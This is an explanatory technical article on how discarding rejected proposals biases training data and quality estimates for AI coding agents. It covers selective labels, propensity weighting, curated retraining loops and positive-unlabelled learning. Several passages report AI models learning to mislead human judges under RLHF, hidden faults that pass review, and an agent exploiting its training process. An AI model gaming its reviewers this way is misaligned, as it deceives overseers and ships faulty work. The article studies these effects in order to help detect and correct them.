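# Why Discarded Human Rejections Matter as a Training Signal

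## Proposals, decisions and outcomes

Many learning systems make proposals that a person then accepts or rejects, such as an answer to a question, an edit to a program, an action on someone's computer or a loan application. The record of these decisions often becomes training data for the next version of the system. Accepted proposals almost always enter that record, because somebody goes on to use them. Some organisations delete rejected proposals, others keep the text but not the decision, and few find out how a rejected proposal would have worked.

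How much a discarded rejection matters depends on which fact about the proposal is missing. It may be the verdict, which is what the reviewer decided, or the outcome, which is how the proposal turns out if someone carries it out. In software, where researchers can sometimes check both, the verdict is only a rough stand-in for the outcome.

### From the system to the log

In one case, the coding agent Devin opened a pull request (a request that maintainers merge a change into the shared code) on the scheduling software Cal.com. According to the description, a function that computes free time slots took around 6 seconds on hundreds of date ranges, and a better lookup method had cut this to about 70 milliseconds. Three minutes later, a maintainer suggested a tighter time limit for the accompanying test. A second maintainer approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it opened.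 *Merged, Not Measured* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) traces the exchange and notes that nobody reported re-running the measurement.

The proposal here is the code change, and the decision is the merge. The outcome is whether the function runs faster in use and still returns the right slots. The log is GitHub's public record. It contains the change and the merge, but its only information about the speed-up is the agent's own claim. If the maintainers had closed the request instead, no user would have run the new function, and the claim would have remained unverified.

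Qi and colleagues collected 1,262 performance fixes of this sort, by six agents in 582 repositories. Maintainers merged 57% of the fixes on which they reached a decision, and gave no reason for 61% of their rejections. The researchers then ran some of the code themselves. The claimed speed-up held in 6 of 23 rejected fixes. Of 30 merged fixes, 18 met the study's criterion for delivering the claimed gain, 3 brought a smaller gain than claimed, and 9 brought no significant gain or made the code slower. Both samples are small, and they were chosen differently, since the rejected fixes all came with a reported measurement and the merged ones all changed a test. The rejected fixes also got only three runs each, mostly on workloads that an agent had built. The two results therefore don't measure how well maintainers judge fixes, but they do show that maintainers merge some fixes that fail to deliver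 and reject some that work.

METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, examined agents' code changes that had passed the automated tests of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark built from real software issues. It found that maintainers would not have merged roughly half of them, even after allowing for noise in the maintainers' decisions. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so the figure is a poor guide to current agents. The finding is still a reason not to treat test results and maintainers' decisions as interchangeable.

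Some rejections are hardly judgements on the work. *Do AI Coding Agents Write Infrastructure as Code Like Humans?* (2026) reports a manual review of 60 rejected pull requests in which AI agents had changed the configuration files that define servers and networks. The review found no reason for 27 of the rejections. Another 12 pull requests had been replaced by other ones. Only 6 were closed after objections to the approach or failing checks.

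### A running example

Suppose a coding agent makes 1,000 proposals and a reviewer accepts or rejects each one. Suppose also that someone later determines whether each proposal, including the rejected ones, was sound or faulty, which almost never happens in practice. Of the proposals, 600 are routine, such as correcting an error message, and 400 are risky, such as changing how the program handles payments.

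| | Sound | Faulty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine, accepted | 530 | 10 | 540 |
| Routine, rejected | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Risky, accepted | 100 | 20 | 120 |
| Risky, rejected | 50 | 230 | 280 |
| All proposals | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |

The reviewer accepted 660 proposals, of which 30 (4.5%) are faulty. Of all 1,000 proposals the agent wrote, 300 (30%) are faulty. The 4.5% rate applies only to code that this reviewer accepted. If an engineer relied on that rate and let the agent merge its own work, 30% of the merged proposals would be faulty.

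The reviewer in this example is good at the job but sometimes wrong. Of the 340 proposals the reviewer rejected, 270 were faulty and 70 were sound.

### When a rejection is a label and when it hides one

Whether those 340 rejections count as data or as missing data depends on what one wants to predict. If the aim is to predict whether the reviewer will approve, a rejection is as good a label as an approval, so the 660 approvals and 340 rejections form a complete set of labels.

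If the aim is to predict whether the code is faulty, the same rejection prevents the event that would have supplied the label. The example then has 660 known outcomes and 340 blanks. Filling the blanks with "faulty", on the ground that the reviewer presumably had a reason, would put the fault rate at 37% and teach a model that 70 sound changes were faulty.

Much chatbot training has the first aim, predicting approval. The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which Lambert (2025) breaks into three steps in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect human preferences, most often by asking people which of several answers to the same prompt is better, and use these judgements to train a reward model, which scores any answer by how well people would like it. Finally, they train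 the language model to produce answers that score highly. Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning that it gives a probability distribution over possible outputs for each input. Training shifts that distribution towards outputs with high scores, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the original distribution.

RLHF is now one part of a longer process called post-training. Another part, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, works in areas such as mathematics where a program can check the answer, so its training signal is closer to an outcome than to a verdict. Datasets usually label the losing answer in an RLHF comparison "rejected", but Lambert points out that the winning answer is often not correct in any absolute sense, only better than the alternatives. By the same reasoning, the losing answer may be acceptable. "Dispreferred" describes it better,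 since nobody decided against using it.

When the aim is to predict outcomes, the difficulty is called selective labels, because outcomes exist only for the cases that a decision-maker accepted. The name comes from *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017), by Lakkaraju and colleagues, which uses the example of bail, where a court learns whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Lenders likewise see repayment only on the loans they make, and employers see job performance only in the people they hire, an example from *Optimal Policies for the Homogeneous Selective Labels Problem* (2020). Medical researchers identified the problem earlier and call it verification bias. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes on diagnostic tests. Researchers can misjudge the accuracy of such a test when only some patients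 go on to the definitive test.

### Four kinds of log

The log limits what anyone can later learn about the rejected proposals, and an accepts-only log records the least. For the invented agent, it would contain the 660 accepted code changes, perhaps with their outcomes, but nothing about the 340 rejected ones, not even how many there were. Someone with only this log would think that 18% of the agent's proposals were risky, when the true share is 40%.

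A log of accepts plus an unlabelled pool arises when the system stores everything it generates but the interface records only clicks on "accept". In the example, all 1,000 proposals are on file, with 660 marked as accepted and 340 unmarked. All 340 were rejected, but the log doesn't show that. In real use, a proposal may also be unmarked because the reviewer never looked at it. This is not rare, since Qi and colleagues cite earlier work in which most agent pull requests received no human review.

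Training a classifier on such a log is called positive-unlabelled (PU) learning. Bekker and Davis (2020) explain in *Learning From Positive and Unlabeled Data* that an unlabelled item may be truly negative, or it may be a positive that the labelling process missed, like a disease missing from a medical record because the patient never saw a doctor. Under their basic definition, every labelled item is truly positive. This is correct if "positive" means "approved by the reviewer", but if it means "sound", 30 of the 660 marks in the example are wrong.

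A third possibility is to record every decision, but outcomes only for accepted cases. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) describes how such a log grows. The decision-maker deploys a model, scores each new case from its features, accepts it if the score reaches a threshold, and sees outcomes only for accepted cases. This log is complete for predicting approval. For predicting faults, it lacks the outcomes of the 340 rejected changes, but it records their number and features, which is enough to set limits. The agent's fault rate must lie between 3%, if every rejected change was sound, and 37%, if every one was faulty.

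Bounds like these help compare an untried AI system with the people now making the decisions. In *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, a commentary on work by Ben-Michael and colleagues, D'Amour (2025) explains that the width of the bounds depends on the share of cases that the humans rejected and the AI would have accepted. There are no such cases if the AI is merely stricter than the humans, but there are many if it would accept more often, and then the log is not enough to determine which is better.

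The most complete of the four logs contains all decisions, along with outcomes for some rejected proposals as well as accepted ones. Outcomes for rejected proposals are easier to get in software, because an engineer can run a rejected change in a separate copy of the program, as Qi and colleagues did. A bank can't find out whether a borrower would have repaid a loan it never made. Outside software, the usual way to get such outcomes is random approval, which means accepting a small random share of the cases one would otherwise decline.

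Testing a small number of rejected changes can be enough to estimate the overall fault rate if they are chosen at random. If an engineer tests a random 34 of the 340 rejected changes, about 27 will prove faulty. Each tested change represents ten rejected ones, so this suggests about 270 faults among the rejected changes. Adding the 30 among the accepted changes gives 300 in 1,000, which is the true rate. A sample chosen for convenience may not be representative. Qi and colleagues re-ran only the rejected fixes that reported a measurement and could still run, and these may be better or worse than rejected fixes in general.

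### Missing at random, and not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by why it is missing. Labels are missing at random if, given the recorded features, whether a label is missing does not depend on its value. Otherwise, they are missing not at random. Data missing at random can still be missing very unevenly. For example, a reviewer might accept 90% of routine changes and 30% of risky ones, choosing at random within each type. The outcomes are then missing at random as long as the log records each change's type.

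Those acceptance rates are propensities. An item's propensity is the probability that someone selects, labels or accepts it, given its recorded features. (Bekker and Davis use the word more narrowly, for the probability that a positive item receives its label.) Once the propensities are known, a standard correction is inverse-propensity weighting, which counts each observed item 1/propensity times so that it stands in for similar items that nobody observed. For the fault rate,

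$$\text{estimated fault rate} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i\ \text{accepted}} \frac{y_i}{e(x_i)}$$

where *N* is the number of all proposals, *y* is 1 for a faulty change and 0 for a sound one, and *e*(*x*) is the propensity of a change with features *x*.

The formula works for the reviewer who draws lots. Of the 600 routine changes, 50 are faulty, so the 540 accepted ones would include 45 faulty changes on average. Of the 400 risky changes, 250 are faulty, so the 120 accepted ones would include 75 on average. Dividing each count by its acceptance rate gives 45 / 0.9 = 50 and 75 / 0.3 = 250, for a total of 300 faulty changes in 1,000 proposals, or 30%.

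The reviewer in the running example has the same propensities, 0.9 and 0.3, but reads the code, so the accepted changes include only 10 routine faults and 20 risky ones. The formula scales these up to about 11 and 67, which gives an estimated fault rate of 7.8%. This is closer to the true 30% than the 4.5% among accepted changes, because the weights restore the proper share of risky changes, but it is still far too low. Within each type, the reviewer was more likely to reject the faulty changes, and the log has no feature that reflects what the reviewer noticed. The reviewer's competence therefore makes the outcomes missing not at random.

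D'Amour makes the general point that people may act on "intangibles" that no one records, which rules out an unbiased estimate of the unseen outcomes. An analyst cannot detect this bias from the log, because the 660 known outcomes would look the same if the rejected changes of each type had been no worse than the accepted ones. In that case, 7.8% would be the right answer. Richer records help to the extent that they capture what the reviewer was reacting to, such as a failed test or a file that the agent should not have touched.

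Weighting also requires that every kind of proposal have some chance of acceptance. The strict threshold that Valdrighi and colleagues study violates this requirement, since every case below the threshold has a propensity of zero. If the reviewer turned down all changes to the payment code, no choice of weights could make up for that, because the log would contain no accepted payment changes to count more heavily.

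## What goes wrong when only accepted proposals are kept

The weights in the last example came from two acceptance rates, 90% for routine changes and 30% for risky ones. An engineer needs counts of both accepted and rejected changes to calculate those rates. An accepts-only log omits the rejected changes, so the engineer can't calculate the weights from it, even if they assume that the outcomes are missing at random.

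### Approval rates

Write *x* for the recorded features of a proposal, such as whether it is routine or risky. By Bayes' rule,

$$\Pr(\text{accept}\mid x)=\frac{\Pr(x\mid\text{accept})\,\Pr(\text{accept})}{\Pr(x)}$$

An accepts-only log provides only one of the three terms on the right, Pr(*x* | accept), the mix of features among accepted proposals. In the running example, 120 of the 660 accepted changes are risky, or 18.2%. The other two terms are the overall acceptance rate (66%) and the share of all proposals that are risky (40%), and both depend on the 340 missing rejections. With all three terms, we can calculate the acceptance rate for risky changes as 0.182 × 0.66 / 0.40 = 0.30.

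Now suppose the agent had made only 660 proposals, 540 routine and 120 risky, and the reviewer had accepted them all. The acceptance rate for risky changes would be 100%, but the accepts-only log would be identical. A longer log of the same kind would not distinguish the two cases either.

Ecologists face this problem when they have records of where people have seen a species but not of where it is absent. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) treats the expected number of sightings as the species' abundance multiplied by the rate at which people record it. Doubling the abundance and halving the recording rate leaves the expected number unchanged, so sightings alone cannot separate the two, however many there are. Similarly, 120 accepted risky changes could come from 400 proposals accepted at 30% or 240 accepted at 50%.

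A random sample of the agent's proposals, even without the decisions on them, would show that 40% of proposals are risky, compared with 18.2% of accepted ones. The engineer could then calculate that the reviewer accepts routine changes at three times the rate of risky ones, but not the rates themselves, which could be 90% and 30% or 60% and 20%. *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data* (2012) reaches the same conclusion about species, that such data can give a relative rate of occurrence at best.

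Converting relative rates to absolute ones requires a further fact. *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence* (Wang, Samarasekara and Stone, 2022) uses places where the species is certain to occur. The equivalent here would be a kind of change that the reviewer always accepts. If the engineer wrongly assumed this of routine changes, the estimate for risky ones would be 33% instead of 30%. The error is small only because the assumption is nearly true. It is easier to keep a tally of how many proposals of each kind the reviewer saw, which gives the exact approval rate for each kind without storing the text of any rejected proposal.

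GitHub keeps unmerged pull requests, so researchers can calculate merge rates for coding agents. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) covers 33,596 pull requests by five agents and finds merge rates from 43% for Copilot to 83% for OpenAI Codex. The agents date from 2025 or earlier, so these rates are out of date, but they still show how misleading a record of merges alone would be. Copilot had 2,139 merged requests and Cursor had 1,005, so Copilot would look about twice as successful, although maintainers merged 43% of its requests and 65% of Cursor's. Unmerged requests also tended to change more files and lines of code, so a record of merges alone would make the agents' changes look smaller than they were.

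### Quality among accepted proposals

Many organisations care more about the quality of a system's work than its approval rate, but they measure quality on the work they kept. In the running example, 16.7% of the accepted risky changes are faulty, compared with 62.5% of all the risky changes the agent proposed. For routine changes, the figures are 1.9% and 8.3%. Measuring only accepted changes therefore understates the agent's fault rate by about 6 percentage points on routine work and 46 on risky work.

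The size of the gap depends on two things:

$$\text{gap} = (\text{share rejected}) \times (\text{fault rate among rejects} - \text{fault rate among accepts})$$

The second factor happens to be about 65 points for both routine and risky changes, so the difference comes from the share rejected, which is 10% for routine changes and 70% for risky ones. The measured quality is therefore least reliable where the reviewer intervenes most, which is often where people most want to know whether the agent can work without a reviewer.

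A decline in the agent can also be hard to see. Suppose an update makes it propose 500 faulty risky changes instead of 250, with everything else the same, and the reviewer still catches 92% of them. The fault rate rises from 30% to 44% among all proposals and from 4.5% to 7.4% among accepted ones. The main sign of trouble would be the rise in rejections from 340 to 570, which an accepts-only log omits.

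Corbin and colleagues (2023), cited in *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels*, found that testing a medical prediction model only on patients with known outcomes can substantially bias estimates of its performance on the patients it is meant for. Researchers have also measured how much lenders overestimate a credit model's performance when they test it only on the loans they granted.

A full record of decisions at least allows bounds, such as those that *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) derives for cases where the decision-maker acted on unrecorded information. An accepts-only log doesn't allow even these. The earlier limits of 3% and 37% on the agent's fault rate relied on knowing that there were 340 rejections. Without that number, the 30 known faults are compatible with almost any fault rate.

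In software, the accepted version may not be the agent's own work. Qi and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which maintainers merged most of Claude Code's pull requests, but nearly half of those merged had first been revised by a person. If a log keeps only the merged code, those corrections appear to be the agent's work.

### Retraining on accepted proposals

Developers may go on to train the next version of the agent on the accepted proposals. Ordinary supervised training pushes a model towards producing outputs in the same proportions as its training data. Here those proportions are Pr(*x* | accept), the one term that the log does supply. If *x* now stands for a particular output, *p*ₜ(*x*) is the probability that version *t* produces it, and *a*(*x*) is the reviewer's acceptance rate for it, then

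$$p_{t+1}(x)=\frac{p_t(x)\,a(x)}{\sum_{x'}p_t(x')\,a(x')}$$

Each round of training multiplies an output's probability by its acceptance rate and divides it by the overall acceptance rate. So *t* rounds multiply the ratio between the probabilities of two kinds of output by the ratio of their acceptance rates, raised to the power *t*.

When only accepted proposals are kept, a rejection never counts against the model directly. A rejected output becomes rarer only because accepted ones fill the training data. At least one coding agent has learned to exploit a training process that discarded its failures. Training on accepted proposals alone can still work well, and in some settings it is enough.

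To follow the running example over several rounds, we split its 300 faulty changes into 280 with visible faults, which the reviewer can usually spot, and 20 with hidden faults, which look fine on reading. The reviewer accepts 90% of sound changes, 95% of changes with hidden faults and about 4% of changes with visible faults. The accepted set then contains 630 sound changes, 19 with hidden faults and 11 with visible faults, for the same total of 660 as before.

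| Rounds of retraining | Sound | Visible faults | Hidden faults | All faults | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70.0% | 28.0% | 2.0% | 30.0% | 66.0% |
| 1 | 95.5% | 1.7% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 88.7% |
| 2 | 96.8% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 3.2% | 90.1% |
| 10 | 95.3% | 0.0% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 90.2% |
| 50 | 70.1% | 0.0% | 29.9% | 29.9% | 91.5% |

In the first two rounds, visible faults almost disappear, and the total fault rate falls from 30% to 3.2%. The remaining faults are hidden, and each round multiplies their ratio to sound work by 0.95 / 0.90, or about 1.056. Over ten rounds the ratio grows by a factor of about 1.7, from 2:70 to 3.4:70. By round 50, faults are as common as they were at the start, although the approval rate has risen throughout.

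Fifty rounds of training on only the agent's own accepted work is an extreme case. The calculation also assumes that training copies the accepted proportions exactly, that the reviewer never changes, and that hidden faults pass review slightly more easily than sound work. The last assumption is plausible for some faults, because a change that ignores a rare case is shorter and easier to read than one that handles it. If the reviewer accepted hidden faults and sound work alike at 90%, the ratio would stay at 2:70, and if hidden faults passed at only 85%, they would slowly disappear. The developers could not tell from the log which of these situations they were in.

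The table also groups all sound work together, but the reviewer in the example accepts 96% of sound routine changes and only 67% of sound risky ones. The agent starts with 27 sound risky changes for every 100 sound routine ones, and after ten rounds it would make fewer than one per 100. Changes with hidden faults would become more common relative to sound risky changes, but not relative to sound routine ones, which pass review even more easily. The agent would have learned to avoid the payment code, and its approval rate would be very high.

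### Experiments with curated output

Research on this kind of loop mostly concerns image generators. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) starts with the example of Midjourney, an image service that offers four pictures for each request. The user picks one to enlarge, and a public dataset called JourneyDB collects the enlarged pictures. JourneyDB is therefore an accepts-only log, and developers may train later models on it.

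In their mathematical model, the generator produces *K* candidates, a person picks one, and the next generator trains on the picks. Each candidate has a reward *r*(*x*), a number for how much people like it, and the chance of picking it is proportional to *e* to the power *r*(*x*). When *K* is large, retraining gives

$$p_{t+1}(x)\propto p_t(x)\,e^{r(x)}$$

This is the earlier formula with *e*ʳ in place of the acceptance rate, but here a person must pick one of several candidates even if all are poor. Ferbach and colleagues prove that the average of *e*ʳ rises in every round by at least an amount proportional to its variance. The rise stops only when no variance is left, and by then every output has the highest reward that the first model could reach. They also show that *t* rounds are equivalent to RLHF with a penalty of 1/*t* for moving away from the original distribution. Repeated filtering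 is therefore a form of preference training whose penalty weakens every round, and it may happen unintentionally.

One test of this used CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as airplanes, cats and ships. In each round, a model generated 50,000 images and a simulated chooser kept 2,500 of them. When the chooser preferred airplanes, the output collapsed towards airplanes within ten rounds, as expected. A second experiment is more relevant to code review because the chooser had no favourite class. It preferred images that a classifier labelled most confidently. The class proportions still became more and more unequal, because some classes are easier to recognise.

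*Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (Yi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) studies yes-or-no filtering, which is closer to what a reviewer does. Its theory uses linear regression, where a model estimates the coefficients of a straight-line relationship. The verifier, which plays the reviewer's role, has its own estimate of the coefficients and accepts a generated data point if it lies close enough to what that estimate predicts. Filtering removes random error from the model's next estimate, because extreme data points fail the check, but it also adds any systematic error in the verifier's estimate. The model improves as long as the reduction in random error outweighs the added systematic error.

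Over many rounds, however, the estimate converges on the verifier's coefficients, whether or not they are correct. A stricter verifier only makes it converge faster. This is probably the most useful result in the literature for someone running a review process, because people naturally respond to bad output by tightening the review, which doesn't correct a systematic error in the reviewer's judgement.

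Yi and colleagues also found that good filtering can help a lot. They trained an image generator on only 500 handwritten digits, then retrained it for 40 rounds, each time on the 10% of its output that a second model, the verifier, rated most realistic. The best result on a standard measure of image quality, where lower is better, was 21.2, compared with 17.6 for a generator trained on all 60,000 real digits. Retraining without a filter severely degraded the images. With weaker verifiers, the generator stopped improving early, and some verifiers made it worse. They had to choose the best 10% separately for each digit, because otherwise the digits that are easiest to generate would have dominated the training data.

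They found a similar pattern with a small language model that summarised news articles. Over 15 rounds of filtered retraining, its scores rose and then levelled off, while unfiltered retraining brought no real gain. The filter compared each summary with a reference written in advance, so it had more information than most human reviewers have.

In practice, reviewers' tastes may also change as they get used to a system's output. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) simulated a user whose taste drifted towards whatever the model was producing. When the user initially preferred airplanes, the share of airplanes in the output rose from about 10% to over 95% in 20 rounds. The model ended up producing cats instead when the initial preference was for cats. The speed of the drift made little difference, so most of the damage seems to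 come from the filtering itself.

### Fresh data and mixed preferences

The usual remedy is to mix in data from outside the loop. When Ferbach and colleagues made two-thirds of each training set real images, the ten classes stayed roughly equal, and the average reward still rose before leveling off. Wei and colleagues used 90% real images and also kept the classes close to equal, whichever class the user had preferred at first. They prove that enough outside data leads to a single stable result regardless of the starting point. However, at the selectivity used in their experiments, the proof covers only training sets in which less than a billionth of the data is curated, so the support for realistic mixtures comes from the experiments.

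The content of the outside data matters as well as the amount. Wei and colleagues wanted each of four classes to keep at least 8% of the output. Equal amounts of real images from all ten classes did not achieve this when they made up half of the training data, but a mixture designed for the purpose did when it made up a third. For the coding agent, this would mean adding risky but sound changes that people had written, since the filter removes changes of that kind.

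*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) finds that a limited amount of real data is not enough to protect a model when an attacker corrupts some of the curation choices in its training loop.

Keeping old data seems to matter too. Much of the work on "model collapse" concerns loops with no human selection, where random errors build up from one model to the next. *Model Collapse Is Avoidable Even as Real Data Vanishes* (2026) reviews proofs that performance in these loops degrades without limit if each round's data replaces the last, but that the damage stays bounded if developers keep adding to one growing collection. Those proofs don't cover a biased reviewer, whose errors all point the same way.

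*Curated Synthetic Data Doesn't Have to Collapse* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2026) argues that a loop can stay diverse without real data if the people choosing want different things. In its CIFAR-10 experiment, diversity was measured by entropy, which is 0 if all images belong to one class and 2.30 if all ten classes are equally common. Entropy fell to 0.03 with one preference. It was 1.10 with two equally influential preferences and 1.69 with five, which is about what an even spread over five or six classes would give. However, the preferences need nearly equal influence. When one of two preferences governed 70% of the choices, entropy was 0.04, almost as low as with a single preference.

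This remedy also requires each preference to govern a fixed share of the picks, however rare its favourite images become. The experiment meets this condition, but review logs usually don't. If two reviewers accept or reject each proposal they see, and developers pool the accepts, the formula for a single reviewer applies with the average of their acceptance rates. The output then drifts towards whatever has the highest average rate, and the reviewer who accepts less has less influence. Developers could correct this by taking an equal number of accepted proposals from each reviewer, but trade-offs would remain. An earlier paper, *The Alignment Game* (Falahati, Mohammadi Amiri and colleagues, 2025), proves that repeated curation by two parties cannot simultaneously preserve diversity, give both equal influence and avoid dependence on the starting point.

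Fresh data also limits the growth of hidden faults, but it doesn't bring their share below the share in the fresh data. Suppose half of each training set for the coding agent consisted of human-written changes, of which 2% had hidden faults and the rest were sound. With the same acceptance rates as before, the share of hidden faults in the agent's output would settle at about 2.1% instead of climbing.

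### Faults that reviewers cannot see

Keeping the rejections would solve several of these problems, since the engineer could calculate approval rates, notice when the reviewer's workload grew, and see that sound risky changes were disappearing. But the rejections would not reveal the hidden faults, because 19 of the 20 changes with hidden faults in the example were accepted and have the same label as the accepted sound changes. A reward model trained on every decision would learn to predict a 95% chance of approval for changes with hidden faults and 90% for sound ones. Training the agent to score well on that reward model would push it towards hidden faults, possibly faster than retraining on accepted changes would.

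Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, observed something like this. They trained one language model to answer questions about long passages and another to write short programs, and paid people to judge the results before and after RLHF. The judges had three minutes for each answer and ten for each program. RLHF raised the approval rate by 14.3 percentage points for programs, and by 6.0 or 9.4 points for answers, depending on the reward model, but correctness barely improved. Judges also approved more of the wrong outputs. With one reward model, the share of wrong answers they accepted rose from 41% to 65%.

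After training, the programming model made fewer of the common mistakes that people look for, and it wrote partly wrong programs that passed all the tests the judges wrote. The study used small models from 2023 and 2024 and judges in a hurry. As a stand-in for human judgement, it rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests available. Wen and colleagues chose this reward because their judges tended to write a few simple tests, and it matched the judges' verdicts almost as well as the judges matched each other. The effect may well be larger or smaller with current systems and more careful reviewers. But the cause is general, because training on verdicts does not penalise faults that never affect the verdict.

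Finding such faults takes information from after the decision, such as a crash, a failed audit or a later correction. Qi and colleagues cite a 2026 study of 1,210 merged bug fixes by agents, which found that a merge is a weak sign of the code's quality afterwards. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026), a study of follow-up fixes to agents' code, cites research that tracked such code after it entered a project and found that people changed it less often than human-written code, but that the changes were more often corrections. An organisation can collect these later corrections even if it has thrown away every rejection, because they concern accepted work.

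Finding even a small share of the hidden faults after acceptance may make a difference. Suppose the developers in the example removed an accepted change from the training data whenever they found a fault in it before the next round. The ratio of hidden faults to sound work rises each round because 95% of changes with hidden faults pass review, compared with 90% of sound changes. If the developers found just over 5% of the accepted hidden faults in each round, the ratio would stop rising. If they found half, it would fall by nearly half every round.

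## Learning from positive and unlabelled examples

When a log keeps every proposal but discards the reviewer's rejections, predicting the reviewer's decision becomes a positive-unlabelled (PU) learning problem rather than ordinary classification. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* (Bekker and Davis, 2018) gives a medical example of the same loss of known negatives, in which doctors test both ill and healthy patients but record only the positive results.

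PU learning is usually harder, though a large enough pool of unlabelled items can make up for a shortage of known negatives. Kiryo, Niu and colleagues (2017), in *Positive-Unlabeled Learning with Non-Negative Risk Estimator*, cite a rule for when it is likely to beat ordinary classification:

$$\frac{\pi}{\sqrt{n_P}}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{n_U}}<\frac{1-\pi}{\sqrt{n_N}}$$

Here π is the class prior, the share of true positives in the whole population, and the *n*'s are the numbers of labelled positives, unlabelled items and known negatives. If "positive" means that the reviewer approves, the running example has 660 positives and 340 negatives, so its class prior is 0.66. The first term on the left is then 0.026, which already exceeds the 0.018 on the right, so no pool of unlabelled proposals, however large, would make up for the lost rejections. If the developers had recorded only 100 rejections,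 a pool of about 14,500 proposals would be enough. These figures are only a rough guide because the rule compares upper limits on error.

An accepts-only log doesn't even allow PU learning, because it has no pool of unlabelled examples. Without one, a rule that approves everything fits all the data. With a pool, a learner can look for the rule that approves all the known positives and as few other examples as possible. Mansouri and Ben-David (2025), in *Learning from positive and unlabeled examples*, show that this works when some available rule separates the classes perfectly and the labelled positives are typical of all positives.

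Without a pool, the developers can't learn even some very simple rules. Suppose the reviewer's decisions depend on the number of lines and the number of files in a change, and a straight line on a graph of the two separates approvals from rejections. The approved changes form a cluster on the graph, but the line could run along any side of it, so the developers can't tell whether the reviewer objects to long changes or to changes that touch many files. Mansouri and Ben-David discuss an earlier theorem which implies that, in this case, no number of positive examples can guarantee a good rule.

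### From labelled to positive

From here on, *e*(*x*) stands for the narrower labelling propensity, the probability that a positive item with features *x* receives a label. The label frequency, *c*, is the share of all positives that have labels, so it is the average of *e*(*x*) over the positives. If no negative item ever receives a label, then

$$\Pr(\text{labelled}\mid x)=e(x)\,\Pr(\text{positive}\mid x)$$

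Elkan and Noto (2008), in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data*, added the assumption that labels are "selected completely at random", meaning that every positive item has the same chance of a label whatever its features. Then *e*(*x*) equals *c* everywhere, and

$$\Pr(\text{labelled}\mid x)=c\,\Pr(\text{positive}\mid x)$$

So a developer can train an ordinary classifier to tell labelled items from unlabelled ones, treating all the unlabelled ones as negative, and then divide its predictions by *c*.

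For example, suppose the reviewer has time for only half of the agent's proposals and picks them at random. The reviewer would approve 90% of routine changes and 30% of risky ones, so the log marks about 45% of routine changes and 15% of risky ones as accepted. Here *c* is 0.5, and dividing by it recovers the 90% and 30%. A developer who doesn't know *c* can still rank proposals correctly, because dividing every score by the same number doesn't change their order. But the developer needs *c* to set the cut-off for predicting approval. With the usual cut-off of 50%, the model would predict rejection for every routine change. The correct cut-off for these raw scores is 25%.

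To estimate *c*, Elkan and Noto average the classifier's scores over labelled items held out from training. In an artificial example where *c* was 0.2, this gave 0.193 from only 20 labelled items. The method also assumes that the features of each labelled item make it certain to be positive. If items with similar features are sometimes negative, the average falls below *c* and the estimated share of positives is too high. In a comparison by Bekker and Davis, the method's average error in the class prior was 0.27, against 0.08 to 0.13 for the six best methods.

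### Measuring error without negatives

A different approach changes the quantity that training minimises. A classifier's risk is its average loss, or penalty for wrong predictions. Write ℓ(+) for the loss on an item if its true class is positive and ℓ(−) for the loss if it is negative. With averages over positives (*P*) and negatives (*N*), the risk is

$$R=\pi\,E_P[\ell(+)]+(1-\pi)\,E_N[\ell(-)]$$

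The developer has no negatives from which to calculate the second term. But the pool (*U*) is a mixture of positives and negatives, so

$$E_U[\ell(-)]=\pi\,E_P[\ell(-)]+(1-\pi)\,E_N[\ell(-)]$$

Rearranging this and substituting it into the first equation gives

$$R=\pi\,E_P[\ell(+)]+E_U[\ell(-)]-\pi\,E_P[\ell(-)]$$

We treat the whole pool as negative, then subtract the loss that comes from wrongly counting its hidden positives as negatives. Kiryo and colleagues credit this formula to work by du Plessis and colleagues in 2014 and 2015. It is unbiased, meaning that its estimates are right on average if the class prior is correct and the labelled positives are typical.

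We can check the formula on a crude rule that predicts approval for every routine change and rejection for every risky one. The rule is wrong about 120 risky changes that the reviewer approves and 60 routine ones that the reviewer rejects, so its error rate is 18%. The first term is 0.66 × 120/660 = 0.12. The second is 0.60, the share of the pool that the rule approves, and the third is 0.66 × 540/660 = 0.54. The formula therefore gives 0.12 + 0.60 − 0.54 = 0.18, the same error rate, without using any rejections.

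The formula causes trouble with flexible models such as neural networks. Its last two terms together represent the loss on negatives, which can't be below zero, but an estimate from finite samples can be. For example, a model could memorise the 330 accepted changes in the half-reviewed log and predict rejection for everything else. The first term would be 0, the second 0.33 and the third 0.66, giving an estimated error rate of minus 33%. On new proposals, the model would predict rejection every time and be wrong 66% of the time. Because the third term is subtracted, training can lower the estimate by making the model ever more confident about the labelled items, and if the loss has no upper limit, the estimate can fall without limit too.

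Kiryo and colleagues saw this when they trained a network to separate even from odd handwritten digits, using 100 labelled even digits and 59,900 unlabelled ones. The estimated risk on the training data went below zero while the risk on test data rose. Their remedy is to stop the estimated loss on negatives from going below zero:

$$\tilde R=\pi\,E_P[\ell(+)]+\max\{0,\;E_U[\ell(-)]-\pi\,E_P[\ell(-)]\}$$

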